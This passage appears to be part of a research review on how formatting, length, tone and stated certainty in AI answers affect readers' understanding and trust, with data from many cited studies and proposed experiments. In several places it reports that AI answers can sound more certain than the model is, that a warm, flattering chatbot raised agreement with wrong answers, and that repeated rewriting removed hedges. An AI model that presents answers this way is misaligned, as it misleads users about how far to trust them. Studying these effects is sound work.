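Nielsen and Morkes tested five versions of a website in *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective*. The first used the promotional style common on the web at the time. Compared with that version, a concise one scored 58% higher for usability, a scannable one 47% higher and one in neutral language 27% higher. A version with all three changes scored 124% higher.

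In these results, shortening the text alone helped more than making the layout scannable alone. An assistant that adds bullets but also writes more could therefore lose the benefit.

Usability scores also don't measure comprehension, and the site's content suited lists unusually well. SIUE's *Writing for the Web*, a university guide, reproduces a passage about the most-visited places in Nebraska. The neutral version gives visitor numbers in a sentence, including 355,000 for Fort Robinson State Park and 86,598 for Carhenge. The version with all three changes lists six names and leaves out the numbers. The names are easier to find, but readers can no longer tell how much more popular the park was than Carhenge.

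Headings also seem to help people search a text for relevant information. *Caption it! The impact of headings on learning from texts* (Prinz-Weiß and König, 2023) cites an eye-tracking study by Cauchard and colleagues that found this effect.

Some people may not read a dense answer. ODPHP's *Display Content Clearly on the Page*, a US government guide to health websites, warns that users with limited literacy may skip "walls" of text, long sentences and paragraphs of more than three lines. Breaking up an answer could therefore help these readers even if it made the reasoning slightly harder to follow, because they might otherwise skip something important, such as a warning.

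### Remembering what a text said

Psychologists treat headings as one kind of signal. *Text-Signaling Devices and Their Effects on Reading and Memory Processes* (Lorch, 1989) reviewed experiments on signals including titles, summaries and typographical cues, and found that nearly all of them improved memory for the information they pointed to. Prinz-Weiß and König cite a 2018 meta-analysis which found that signals such as headings and summaries raised memory test scores by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a text with these signals would score higher than about 76% of people who read it without them.

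A heading might help because of the information it gives or because it stands out. Lorch, Lemarié and Chen compared these explanations in *Signaling topic structure via headings or preview sentences* (2013). They gave 134 students a text on energy of about 1,400 to 1,550 words. Half saw 16 headings, such as "Air Pollution", and the others saw ordinary sentences with the same information, such as "One of the environmental problems is air pollution".

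Students who had headings recalled an average of 4.33 of the 13 subtopics, while those who had the sentences recalled 3.15. But on 13 questions about facts in the text, the averages were 5.51 and 5.21, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The headings helped students remember which subjects the text covered, but not what it said about them. Someone who reads an AI answer with headings might similarly remember that it discussed side effects but forget what they were.

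In a second experiment, 120 students knew in advance that they would have to write an outline. Some could look at the text as they wrote, while others worked from memory. The table gives the average number of topics the students included, out of 17.

| Version of the text | With the text available | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| No headings or preview sentences | 11.75 | 9.15 |
| Preview sentences | 15.50 | 10.40 |
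| Headings | 16.20 | 12.35 |

Both kinds of signal improved the outlines. Headings helped slightly more than sentences, but the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. Lorch and colleagues suggest that the students noticed the sentences this time because they were looking for the text's structure. A clear opening sentence can therefore provide much of the benefit of a heading, if the reader is paying attention to how the text is organized.

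Readers can also learn to organise a text for themselves. *Effects of Headings on Text Processing Strategies* describes an experiment in which some students learned to build a mental outline as they read a text on 12 topics. Students who had this training, headings or both remembered the topics and their organisation better than those who had neither.

Signals may change what people remember without increasing how much they remember. *Effects of Organizational Signals on Free Recall of Expository Text* (Lorch and Lorch, 1996) found this in two experiments with 139 students. Lorch and Lorch's *Effects of headings on text recall and summarization* found that headings helped students recall unfamiliar topics but not familiar ones, although the large review mentioned earlier found no such difference across studies. Headings also made students more likely to include a topic in their summaries,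 but only if the text had discussed it briefly. An assistant that puts a heading over a minor point may therefore lead readers to give it more weight.

Signals may also become less effective when a text has too many of them. Lorch and colleagues cite earlier research showing that typographical cues work best when writers use them sparingly, and suspect the same is true of headings. They suggest saving headings for the important divisions in a text and using preview sentences for smaller ones. By that standard, a title and three bold labels are a lot for an 85-word answer about bread.

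In *Using Lists to Improve Text Access*, Seki compared four ways of presenting a list and found that people recalled the items better when each had its own line. In a second experiment, this layout also let them go back and reread particular points.

Five experiments with health flyers, direct mail letters and recipes compared bulleted items with the same items in a paragraph. Bullets improved recall of the items in three experiments but reduced recall of the surrounding text in two. If an assistant puts its main caveat in a sentence below a list, readers may be more likely to forget it. Bullets also helped less when the items were of different kinds, as they are when an assistant lists a cause, a warning and a recommendation together.

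### Following an argument

To understand an argument, a reader has to connect its points. Prinz-Weiß and König tested whether headings help with this by giving 51 students five science texts of about 500 words each, on subjects such as El Niño and the microscopic algae called diatoms. For about half the students, a question in bold introduced each paragraph. After reading all the texts, the students answered six questions on each one, three about details and three that required inferences. For example, they had to name the layer that dead diatoms form on the seabed, which was a detail, and say what happens to diatoms after they die, which required an inference.

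| Average correct answers per text, out of 3 | With headings | Without headings |
|---|---|---|
| Details | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| Inferences | 1.54 | 0.82 |

Students whose text had headings did nearly twice as well on the inference questions, though they read at about the same speed. They also judged their own understanding more accurately. The difference on details wasn't statistically significant, but a moderate benefit could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

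The size of the effect on inferences is also uncertain and could be less than half the estimate. The headings were questions about relationships and processes, which the inference questions also tested. Prinz-Weiß and König suggest that the headings directed attention to this material. A vague heading such as "Key considerations" would help readers much less.

Lists present a different problem. A writer can add a heading without changing the sentences below it, but turning a paragraph into bullets usually means rewriting it. Wylie Communications' *When to use a bulleted list*, a guide from a writing-training company, recommends bullets partly because "they eliminate the need for transitions". Those transitions include words such as "because", "unless" and "therefore", which explain how one claim supports or limits another. Here is a short argument in prose:

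> The stain on your wall comes from condensation, because the wall is colder than the air in the room. Repainting will therefore only hide it for a while, unless you also air the room regularly or insulate the wall.

An assistant might turn it into this list:

> - **Cause:** Condensation and a cold wall
> - **Repainting:** Hides the stain for a while
> - **Other steps:** Air the room regularly or insulate the wall

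The list covers the same points but leaves out how they are related. The reader has to work out that the cold wall causes the condensation, and that fresh paint could last if the owner also dealt with the damp. A reader could easily mistake repainting and airing the room for alternatives.

Research on schoolbooks has tested linking words and layout separately. *Establishing coherence in schoolbook texts* compared texts with and without connectives (words such as "because" and "so"), in continuous paragraphs and with each sentence on a new line. Students connected nearby statements better in history texts that contained connectives. In *Connectives as processing signals*, Van Silfhout, Evers-Vermeul and Sanders (2015) tested 141 Dutch eighth graders on stories and informational texts. Both strong and weak readers did better on questions about how nearby statements connect when the texts had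 connectives.

*Omdat leerlingen moeite hebben met die teksten. Daarom!*, a Dutch report on secondary schools, found that breaking a text into separate lines affected how fast pupils read but not how well they understood it. *Connectives and layout as processing signals* (Van Silfhout, Evers-Vermeul and colleagues, 2014) tracked students' eye movements and found that separate lines slowed them down, while connectives sped them up, especially in continuous text. In *Short sentences, easy to read?*, connectives improved comprehension among children aged seven and eight and line breaks had no effect, though the children found continuous text easier.

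If these findings apply to AI answers, bullets mainly hurt understanding when the assistant drops the linking words. It could keep the reasoning in a list by writing "Repainting only hides the stain unless you also air the room or insulate the wall" as one item. But the evidence is indirect, because the readers were schoolchildren and a full sentence on its own line is easier to understand than a fragment after a bold label.

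Defenders of lists can reply that separate claims are easier to find and check. Someone who wants to know whether insulation helps can go straight to the last bullet instead of looking for the answer in a sentence about paint. Writers can also explain how the items in a list are related. *Research-Based Web Design & Usability Guidelines*, published by the US government, recommends vertical lists for related items and an introductory heading that shows what they have in common.

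The case for lists is strongest when each claim can be true or false independently of the others, as in a list of the awards a film has won. In an argument, the reader also has to check how the claims connect. For example, advice about repainting a stained wall may assume that condensation caused the stain. The advice is wrong if the stain comes from a leaking pipe, and a reader is more likely to notice this if the answer explicitly bases the advice on condensation.

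### How readers experience AI text

Recent studies of AI text mostly measure how clear it seems to readers, without testing what they have understood. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) used 200 passages from language technology research papers, each paired with a GPT-3.5 revision. Twenty researchers in the field compared the versions, with two judging each pair.

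Raters favoured the revised versions by an average of 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement, on a scale from −2 to 2 where 0 meant no preference. The differences are modest, and the raters preferred many of the originals. The gain in clarity isn't surprising, because some of the prompts asked GPT-3.5 to improve coherence or readability. Miletić and Falk removed pairs with visible signs of formatting, so their results concern wording rather than lists or headings.

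In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with some background in machine learning to rate the abstracts of research papers. Some abstracts were the human originals. Llama 3.1 8B had edited some of the others and written the rest from the full papers. The table gives the average clarity ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Abstract | Readers not told who wrote it | Readers told who wrote it |
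|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Human, edited by AI | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| AI | 0.81 | 1.04 |

The AI-edited abstracts had the highest average ratings, but among readers who knew the source, the differences between the three types weren't statistically significant. Readers can also miss important faults when they give ratings like these. Akpinar and colleagues cite Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that AI summaries of scientific work tend to exaggerate and overgeneralise. A summary that leaves out a study's limits may be easier to read but mislead readers about what the study found.

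Research on chatbots gives more direct evidence about formatting, although it also relies on people's reactions. The Nielsen Norman Group, a design consultancy, observed people using chatbots on several companies' sites. In *10 Guidelines for Designing Your Site's AI Chatbots*, Kenderova, Rosala and Kohler (2026) report that small design decisions had a large effect on whether people relied on the chatbots for help.

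*Site Chatbots*, an AI-written summary of the group's research, describes a study with nine participants and eight chatbots. The state of Mississippi's chatbot filled the window with unformatted paragraphs, which overwhelmed people and made them lose interest. A participant who asked the retailer Williams Sonoma's chatbot for cooking tips was delighted to get bullets instead of "one big paragraph". But people also disliked unnecessary material. One person asked an Olympic site who had done a particular flip and wanted only a name, but the answer also included scores and background. The chatbots gave different answers to different questions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the frustration came from formatting and how much from length.

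Regular chatbot users seem to like formatting too. *Chatbot Experience*, a study by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, found that interviewees liked short bullets under clear headings, with some bold text and plenty of white space. The layout seemed to matter to them as much as the content. According to Price (2026), the study covered 53 people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. They had chosen to keep using chatbots, so people who dislike the style may be missing from the sample.

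### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared how well people understand the same AI answer in prose and in bullets. The nine oncology experts mentioned earlier rated summaries from a bulleted prompt as slightly less clear, but they were judging the text rather than learning from it, and the summaries differed in content.

*Auto-Slides* (2025) compared AI-made slides with a ChatGPT summary of the same research papers. The 24 participating researchers rated the slides higher for organisation and for helping them understand. The slides had bullets, but they also had figures and diagrams, and the two systems selected their content separately.

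*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) tested comprehension, but with formats other than lists and headings. Eighteen graduate students read AI reasoning as a graph, as a set of separate attempts with vote counts, or as a debate between models. They answered 82% of the comprehension questions correctly with the graph, 82% with the separate attempts and 79% with the debate. They rated the graph as less effort than the separate attempts, by 0.9 points on a five-point scale. A format can therefore make reading feel easier without measurably improving understanding, though with only 108 trials the study could have missed a modest improvement.

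A much larger study provides a model for the missing experiment. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Google researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions simplified by an AI model, and to answer multiple-choice questions about them. The 31 texts covered subjects from law to biomedicine. The researchers concluded that AI can make complex information easier to understand, and their results held whether or not people could look back at the text. They tested simpler wording, but the same design would work for formatting.

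Each answer would need four versions: prose and bullets, each with and without linking words. Comparing only ordinary prose with ordinary bullets would confuse the effect of the layout with that of the missing linking words. People would have to check the versions by hand for unintended changes. The answers should include independent facts, instructions and arguments, since a single result for all of them could hide that a layout helps with one kind and hurts with another.

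Researchers could then measure how long people take to find a fact, test what they remember the next day and ask questions that require them to connect points. For the stained wall, one question might be whether new paint would last if the owner had already insulated the wall. Researchers could also ask people to rate each answer's clarity, to see whether they prefer the version they understand best.

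Suppose people answer 75% of the reasoning questions correctly after reading prose and 70% after reading bullets. If each person answered one question, the experiment would need about 1,250 readers for each layout to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Google's sample was large enough for that.

Based on the schoolbook research, removing the linking words should lower scores on the reasoning questions in both layouts. If bullets lower those scores even when the linking words are kept, the layout itself is making the argument harder to follow.

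## Whether style changes how much people trust an answer, and rightly

An answer can mislead readers even when every sentence in it is true. Tidy formatting may suggest that the answer was prepared carefully when it wasn't, and a confident tone may hide uncertainty. This is why OpenAI's and Anthropic's standards cover misleading emphasis as well as false statements.

### Structure as a sign of quality

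People often ask about subjects they know little about, so they may judge an answer partly by how it looks. This can be sensible. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all answers are good, and that 60% of the good ones but only 30% of the poor ones have a clear structure. Out of 200 answers, 60 good ones and 30 poor ones would have a clear structure. A reader who sees a clearly structured answer should therefore raise their estimate that it is good from 50% to about 67% (60 out of 90). If the structure is missing, the estimate should fall to about 36% (40 out of 110).

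Now suppose an assistant structures every answer, and half of its answers are still poor. Structure no longer helps the reader tell good answers from poor ones, so the reader should again put the chance that an answer is good at 50%. A reader who still trusted structure as before would put it at 67% for every answer, which is 17 points too high, even though the layout hasn't made any answer worse.

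Readers could unlearn the habit of relying on structure if they found out which answers were wrong, but they often never do. They may also rely on it less once they have other evidence about a model. This could explain why bold text is less strongly linked to votes in longer French conversations, but there are other possible explanations.

The example also shows why judging whether trust is deserved takes two measures. One is user calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, which is off by 17 points here. The other is discrimination, or how well the reader's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This reader's confidence doesn't separate them at all, because the reader gives every answer 67%. A warning that half of the assistant's answers are poor could fix the calibration by lowering every estimate to 50%, but the reader still wouldn't know which answers to doubt.

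### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both in experiments with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

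The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants couldn't see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the letter of its answer. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

To measure calibration, they sorted the estimates into groups by level of confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

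calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |average confidence in group m − share of right answers in group m|

Here nₘ is the number of estimates in group m and N is the total. An error of 0.17 means confidence and accuracy differ by 17 percentage points on average. To measure discrimination, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

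| Model | Whose confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | People's, with ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | People's, with matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | The model's | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | People's, with ordinary explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | People's, with matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | The model's | 0.141 | 0.781 |
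| | People's, with ordinary explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | People's, with matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own confidence predicted correctness much better. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also measured a calibration gap, the difference between people's calibration error and the models'. It was about 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM 2, mostly because people were overconfident, and about 2 points for GPT-4o.

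The choice of questions probably made people look more overconfident than they would be in everyday use. The experiment included many questions that were hard for the models, to cover a wide range of model confidence. GPT-4o got 85% of the original 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment, so anyone who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident. This doesn't explain the poor discrimination, which depends on how people ranked the answers, not on their overall confidence.

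### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that varied in length and in the certainty they expressed. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third kind, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. But the extra text didn't help them recognise errors. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and there was moderate statistical evidence of no difference.

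The models wrote the long explanations by default, when nobody asked for brevity. These explanations also contained more reasoning, so it wasn't foolish of readers to give them more weight. A fuller explanation was a poor sign of accuracy in this test, but the result doesn't show that padding alone would make readers trust an answer more.

Expressions of doubt strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest when the model wrote "I am not sure", higher when it wrote "I am somewhat sure", and highest when it wrote "I am sure". However, telling a model to sound unsure sometimes changed the content of its explanation too. In one short explanation, GPT-3.5 first expressed doubt about its answer, A, which was right, and then wrote that the correct answer was D. In another experiment, with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, and the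 pattern was similar.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's own confidence, by keeping only the estimates where it already did. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" when confidence was 65% or lower and "sure" when it was above about 75%. Both calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, as the table shows.

These gains come from a simulation, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and discrimination was 0.649, which is still better than with ordinary explanations, but by a smaller margin.

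Matched wording didn't lead to better decisions, though. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if the reader has no way to find a better one. Outside an experiment, that doubt might prompt them to look the answer up.

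The researchers suggest two reasons why a model's explanations can sound more certain than the model is. Preference training may reward long, convincing explanations because raters like them. Or, once a model has given an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

### Detail and a confident tone

More detail can persuade people, but it often also gives them more evidence. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied detail and confidence separately in an experiment with 304 people. Before and after reading an AI response, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion.

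Low-detail responses had one source and one key fact, while high-detail responses had at least two of each, plus statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or very confident ("Undoubtedly").

Highly detailed responses moved people's ratings about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position and more than doubled the odds that they would change sides. A more confident tone also had an effect, but the most confident responses weren't the most persuasive.

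| Tone of the response | Average movement towards the AI's position | Effect on changing sides, compared with hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | – |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | Odds roughly doubled |
| Very confident | 13.2 points | No significant difference |

The experiment can't show whether detail or confidence makes people believe false claims, because the AI was always right on the factual questions, and participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 80%. The researchers also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual questions right, which would tend to remove the people the AI had persuaded least. The opinion questions had no correct answers to compare people's trust with.

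Detail doesn't always win trust. In interviews for *U-Lens*, a tool that helps people check long AI answers, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that very specific details often made readers suspicious. But there were only 12 participants, and they read more critically than most people would because they had been asked to mark anything that seemed doubtful.

A single sentence about certainty can change how much people trust an answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people read answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with the model's step-by-step reasoning, which was either sound or contained a deliberate mistake. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one expressing doubt, or neither.

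| Sentence at the end | Trust in the answer, out of 5 | Confidence in own decision, out of 7 | Accepted the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 4.14 | 5.96 | 96% |
| None | 3.97 | 5.59 | 91% |
| Uncertain | 3.75 | 5.31 | 84% |

This is a cleaner test of wording than the experiments that rewrote whole explanations, but it mainly shows how the sentence affected whether people accepted right answers. In the paper's example of flawed reasoning, the model places Miami in California but still correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. People noticed some of these flaws, accepting 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with a mistake in the reasoning.

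Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. Some participants saw it at once, some after a short delay and others only if they clicked a button. The timing had no significant effect on trust, confidence or acceptance, but with about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Only the timing of the reasoning changed, so the experiment also provides little evidence about answers that appear gradually, which did better in the French arena.

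In written comments, several participants wanted reasoning in separate steps so that they could see where it went wrong, and one found bullet points easier to take in. This suggests structure could help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as well as raise trust. The researchers didn't test this, because they kept the structure of the reasoning similar throughout.

### Explanations for wrong answers

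In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations make wrong answers convincing, using hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but would rarely be able to solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

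The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with one addition: the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. "False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
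|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust. Their table doesn't support this, because false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They suggest that those participants couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. That may be true, but it would mean the explanations helped.

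The one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers, by about 4 percentage points, and more right answers, by about 14. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the paper gives no significance tests for its main results. Showing arguments for and against had the best result on wrong answers, but that result is uncertain for the same reasons.

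Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. In those cases, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. An explanation that feels clear may make readers less critical, but participants may also have called the reasoning helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

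The false trust figures would be much lower for an assistant that made fewer mistakes. If nine in ten answers were right, and people accepted right answers and wrong answers each at the same rate as with the one-sided argument, only about 8% of accepted answers would be wrong, though people might still accept more than half of the wrong answers they saw.

### Sources

Accurate citations can help people tell better answers from worse ones. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) gave crowd workers pairs of AI answers in which one was better supported or more complete. The workers chose the answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair again with added information. Depending on the question, this was a list of supporting passages, links from individual statements to their sources, or a note on whether the answer covered several aspects of the topic.

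Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without the additions, and in 165 with them. In 69 comparisons, a worker switched from the worse answer to the better one. Links from individual statements accounted for 27 of these switches, lists of passages for 23 and notes on coverage for 19.

These additions gave workers new information as well as changing the presentation. If an answer had no sources, workers saw a note that it had "no traceable origin", and all the notes were true. The experiment therefore shows that honest information about sources can guide trust. It doesn't show how people would react to invented citations, which misled AI judges much more than formatting did. The workers also always made their first choice without the additions, so some may have changed their minds just because they looked at the pair again.

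The evidence is limited because only 21 people made the 300 comparisons, and six of them made 60% of the judgements. The participants' comments are still useful, though. Some preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and concrete examples often increased trust whether or not they were accurate. For questions of taste, such as the best Marvel film, several saw no need for sources.

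### A warm tone

Of the experiments on tone, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) comes closest to ordinary use, because participants could check the chatbot's answers. The researchers gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with an answer suggested by a chatbot, and three of the suggestions were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

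Roughly half the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one, which gave the same answers but added emoji and emotional words. It opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

People's odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = 0.030). They also seemed more likely to agree with right answers, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The warm tone may therefore have raised agreement in general, not just with wrong answers.

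Warmth had no significant effect on how often people chose the correct answer, even when the chatbot was wrong. Agreement could change without accuracy changing because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The researchers also tested several results, and the one for agreement would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

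Warmth also didn't significantly affect whether people checked the chatbot's answers, which depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who already trusted chatbots checked less, and whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. If this holds more widely, a plainer style may do little to make people who don't usually check answers start doing so.

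The neutral chatbot already scored 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. A larger contrast might have had a larger effect. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the emoji, the praise and the friendly wording, because they always appeared together.

### When AI rewrites a text many times

Style can also change what readers believe by removing signs of doubt from a text. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on the important parts of a text, then gave each result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, for 100 rounds.

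Ten of the texts gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight, but ranged from very hedged (2.4 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness) to extremely assertive (7.2). After 100 rounds, all ten scored close to 4.4. The model therefore defaults to a moderately confident tone, which may be too confident when the evidence is weak and too cautious when it is strong.

Another text set out three views on data privacy in paragraphs. Its final versions averaged 1.13 numbered or bulleted lists, although the original had none and nobody had asked for any. On average, only about one of the three views survived, so a reader would miss much of the disagreement. The share of versions that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%.

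Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each type of content to read either an original or a rewritten version. They report that readers found the rewritten content more credible and polished but less balanced, and remembered its facts less well. These results can't show that formatting or tone caused the higher credibility, because the rewriting changed other things too. For example, it cut the study's news article from 195 words to about 50 and removed two-thirds of the details the researchers were tracking.

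Few texts go through 100 rewrites before someone reads them, but most of the loss in the news article happened within the first 20 rewrites, and its hedges were among the first things to disappear.

### ChatGPT against physicians

Comparisons between AI and human answers usually can't isolate the effect of style, because the answers differ in many ways at once. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used 65 medical questions that patients had posted on Reddit, with answers from both a physician and ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 people read one question and one answer. The researchers told them that either a physician or a chatbot had written the answer, which was true for some participants and false for others. The table gives the average trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

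| Actual author | Participants thought a chatbot wrote it | Participants thought a physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.58 | 3.94 |
| Physician | 2.76 | 3.12 |

People trusted an answer 0.36 points more if they thought a physician had written it. The text itself mattered more. ChatGPT's answers scored 0.82 points higher than the physicians', regardless of who people thought had written them.

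Eleven trained coders, who didn't know who had written each answer, scored the answers on 13 features from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). ChatGPT scored much higher than the physicians for structured responses, averaging 2.04 against 1.29. "Structured" here meant step-by-step guidance and a clear breakdown of what to do, which a writer can provide in ordinary paragraphs.

ChatGPT's answers also differed from the physicians' on almost everything else. They acknowledged patients' feelings more (1.81 against 1.19), contained more medical information (2.07 against 1.51) and encouraged follow-up more (2.71 against 1.61). The largest difference was in how rushed the answers seemed (1.11 for ChatGPT against 2.42 for the physicians). The researchers used the answers unaltered, so length could vary too, and brevity may be one reason some physicians seemed rushed. Any of these features could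 have raised trust.

Ruben and colleagues looked at which features went with higher ratings of empathy, but they don't report the same analysis for trust. Among ChatGPT's answers, warm and unhurried ones scored higher, while structured guidance made no significant difference. Among the physicians' answers, structure did predict higher ratings. Structure may matter more when some answers have it and others don't, as in the example at the start of this section, but this analysis can't rule out other differences between the answers.

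The experiment also doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved. The participants had no way to check the medical advice, and the researchers didn't compare how much participants trusted the advice with how accurate it was.

### Testing formatting itself

Some of these studies changed formatting along with other features, but none changed only lists, headings or bold text. Only three let researchers compare people's reactions to right and wrong answers directly.

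| Study | What differed between versions | Whether formatting changed | Right and wrong answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and expressions of certainty | Not deliberately | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Amount of evidence and confidence of tone | Not deliberately | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Certainty, timing and flaws in the reasoning | Not deliberately | No, only sound and flawed reasoning |
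| Palod and colleagues | Kind of explanation | Not deliberately | Yes |
| Łajewska and Balog | Information about sources and coverage | Source lists and links added | No, only better and worse answers |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warmth | Emoji added, along with warm wording | Yes |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Almost everything | Lists added, while content was lost | No |
| Ruben and colleagues | Almost everything | Not controlled | No |

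The results for length and tone make it plausible that formatting affects trust too, but they don't apply to it directly. A longer explanation adds claims, and "I am sure" is a claim about the answer. Bold text adds no claims, so its effect could be much smaller. Formatting could also help readers if separating the points makes a mistake easier to spot.

A test would need both right and wrong answers, each in a prose and a formatted version with the same wording. Suppose people who read the prose versions are on average 70% confident in right answers and 55% confident in wrong ones. If formatting raised these figures to 78% and 63%, people would trust both kinds of answer more but be no better at telling them apart. If it raised confidence in right answers to 78% but lowered confidence in wrong ones to 50%, it would help people find errors. An experiment with only right answers would show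 the same eight-point rise in both cases.

Researchers could also tell some participants after each question whether the answer was right. If these participants gradually stop trusting formatted answers more than unformatted ones, they had been using formatting as a sign of quality. If they don't, experience with AI may not be enough to correct the habit.
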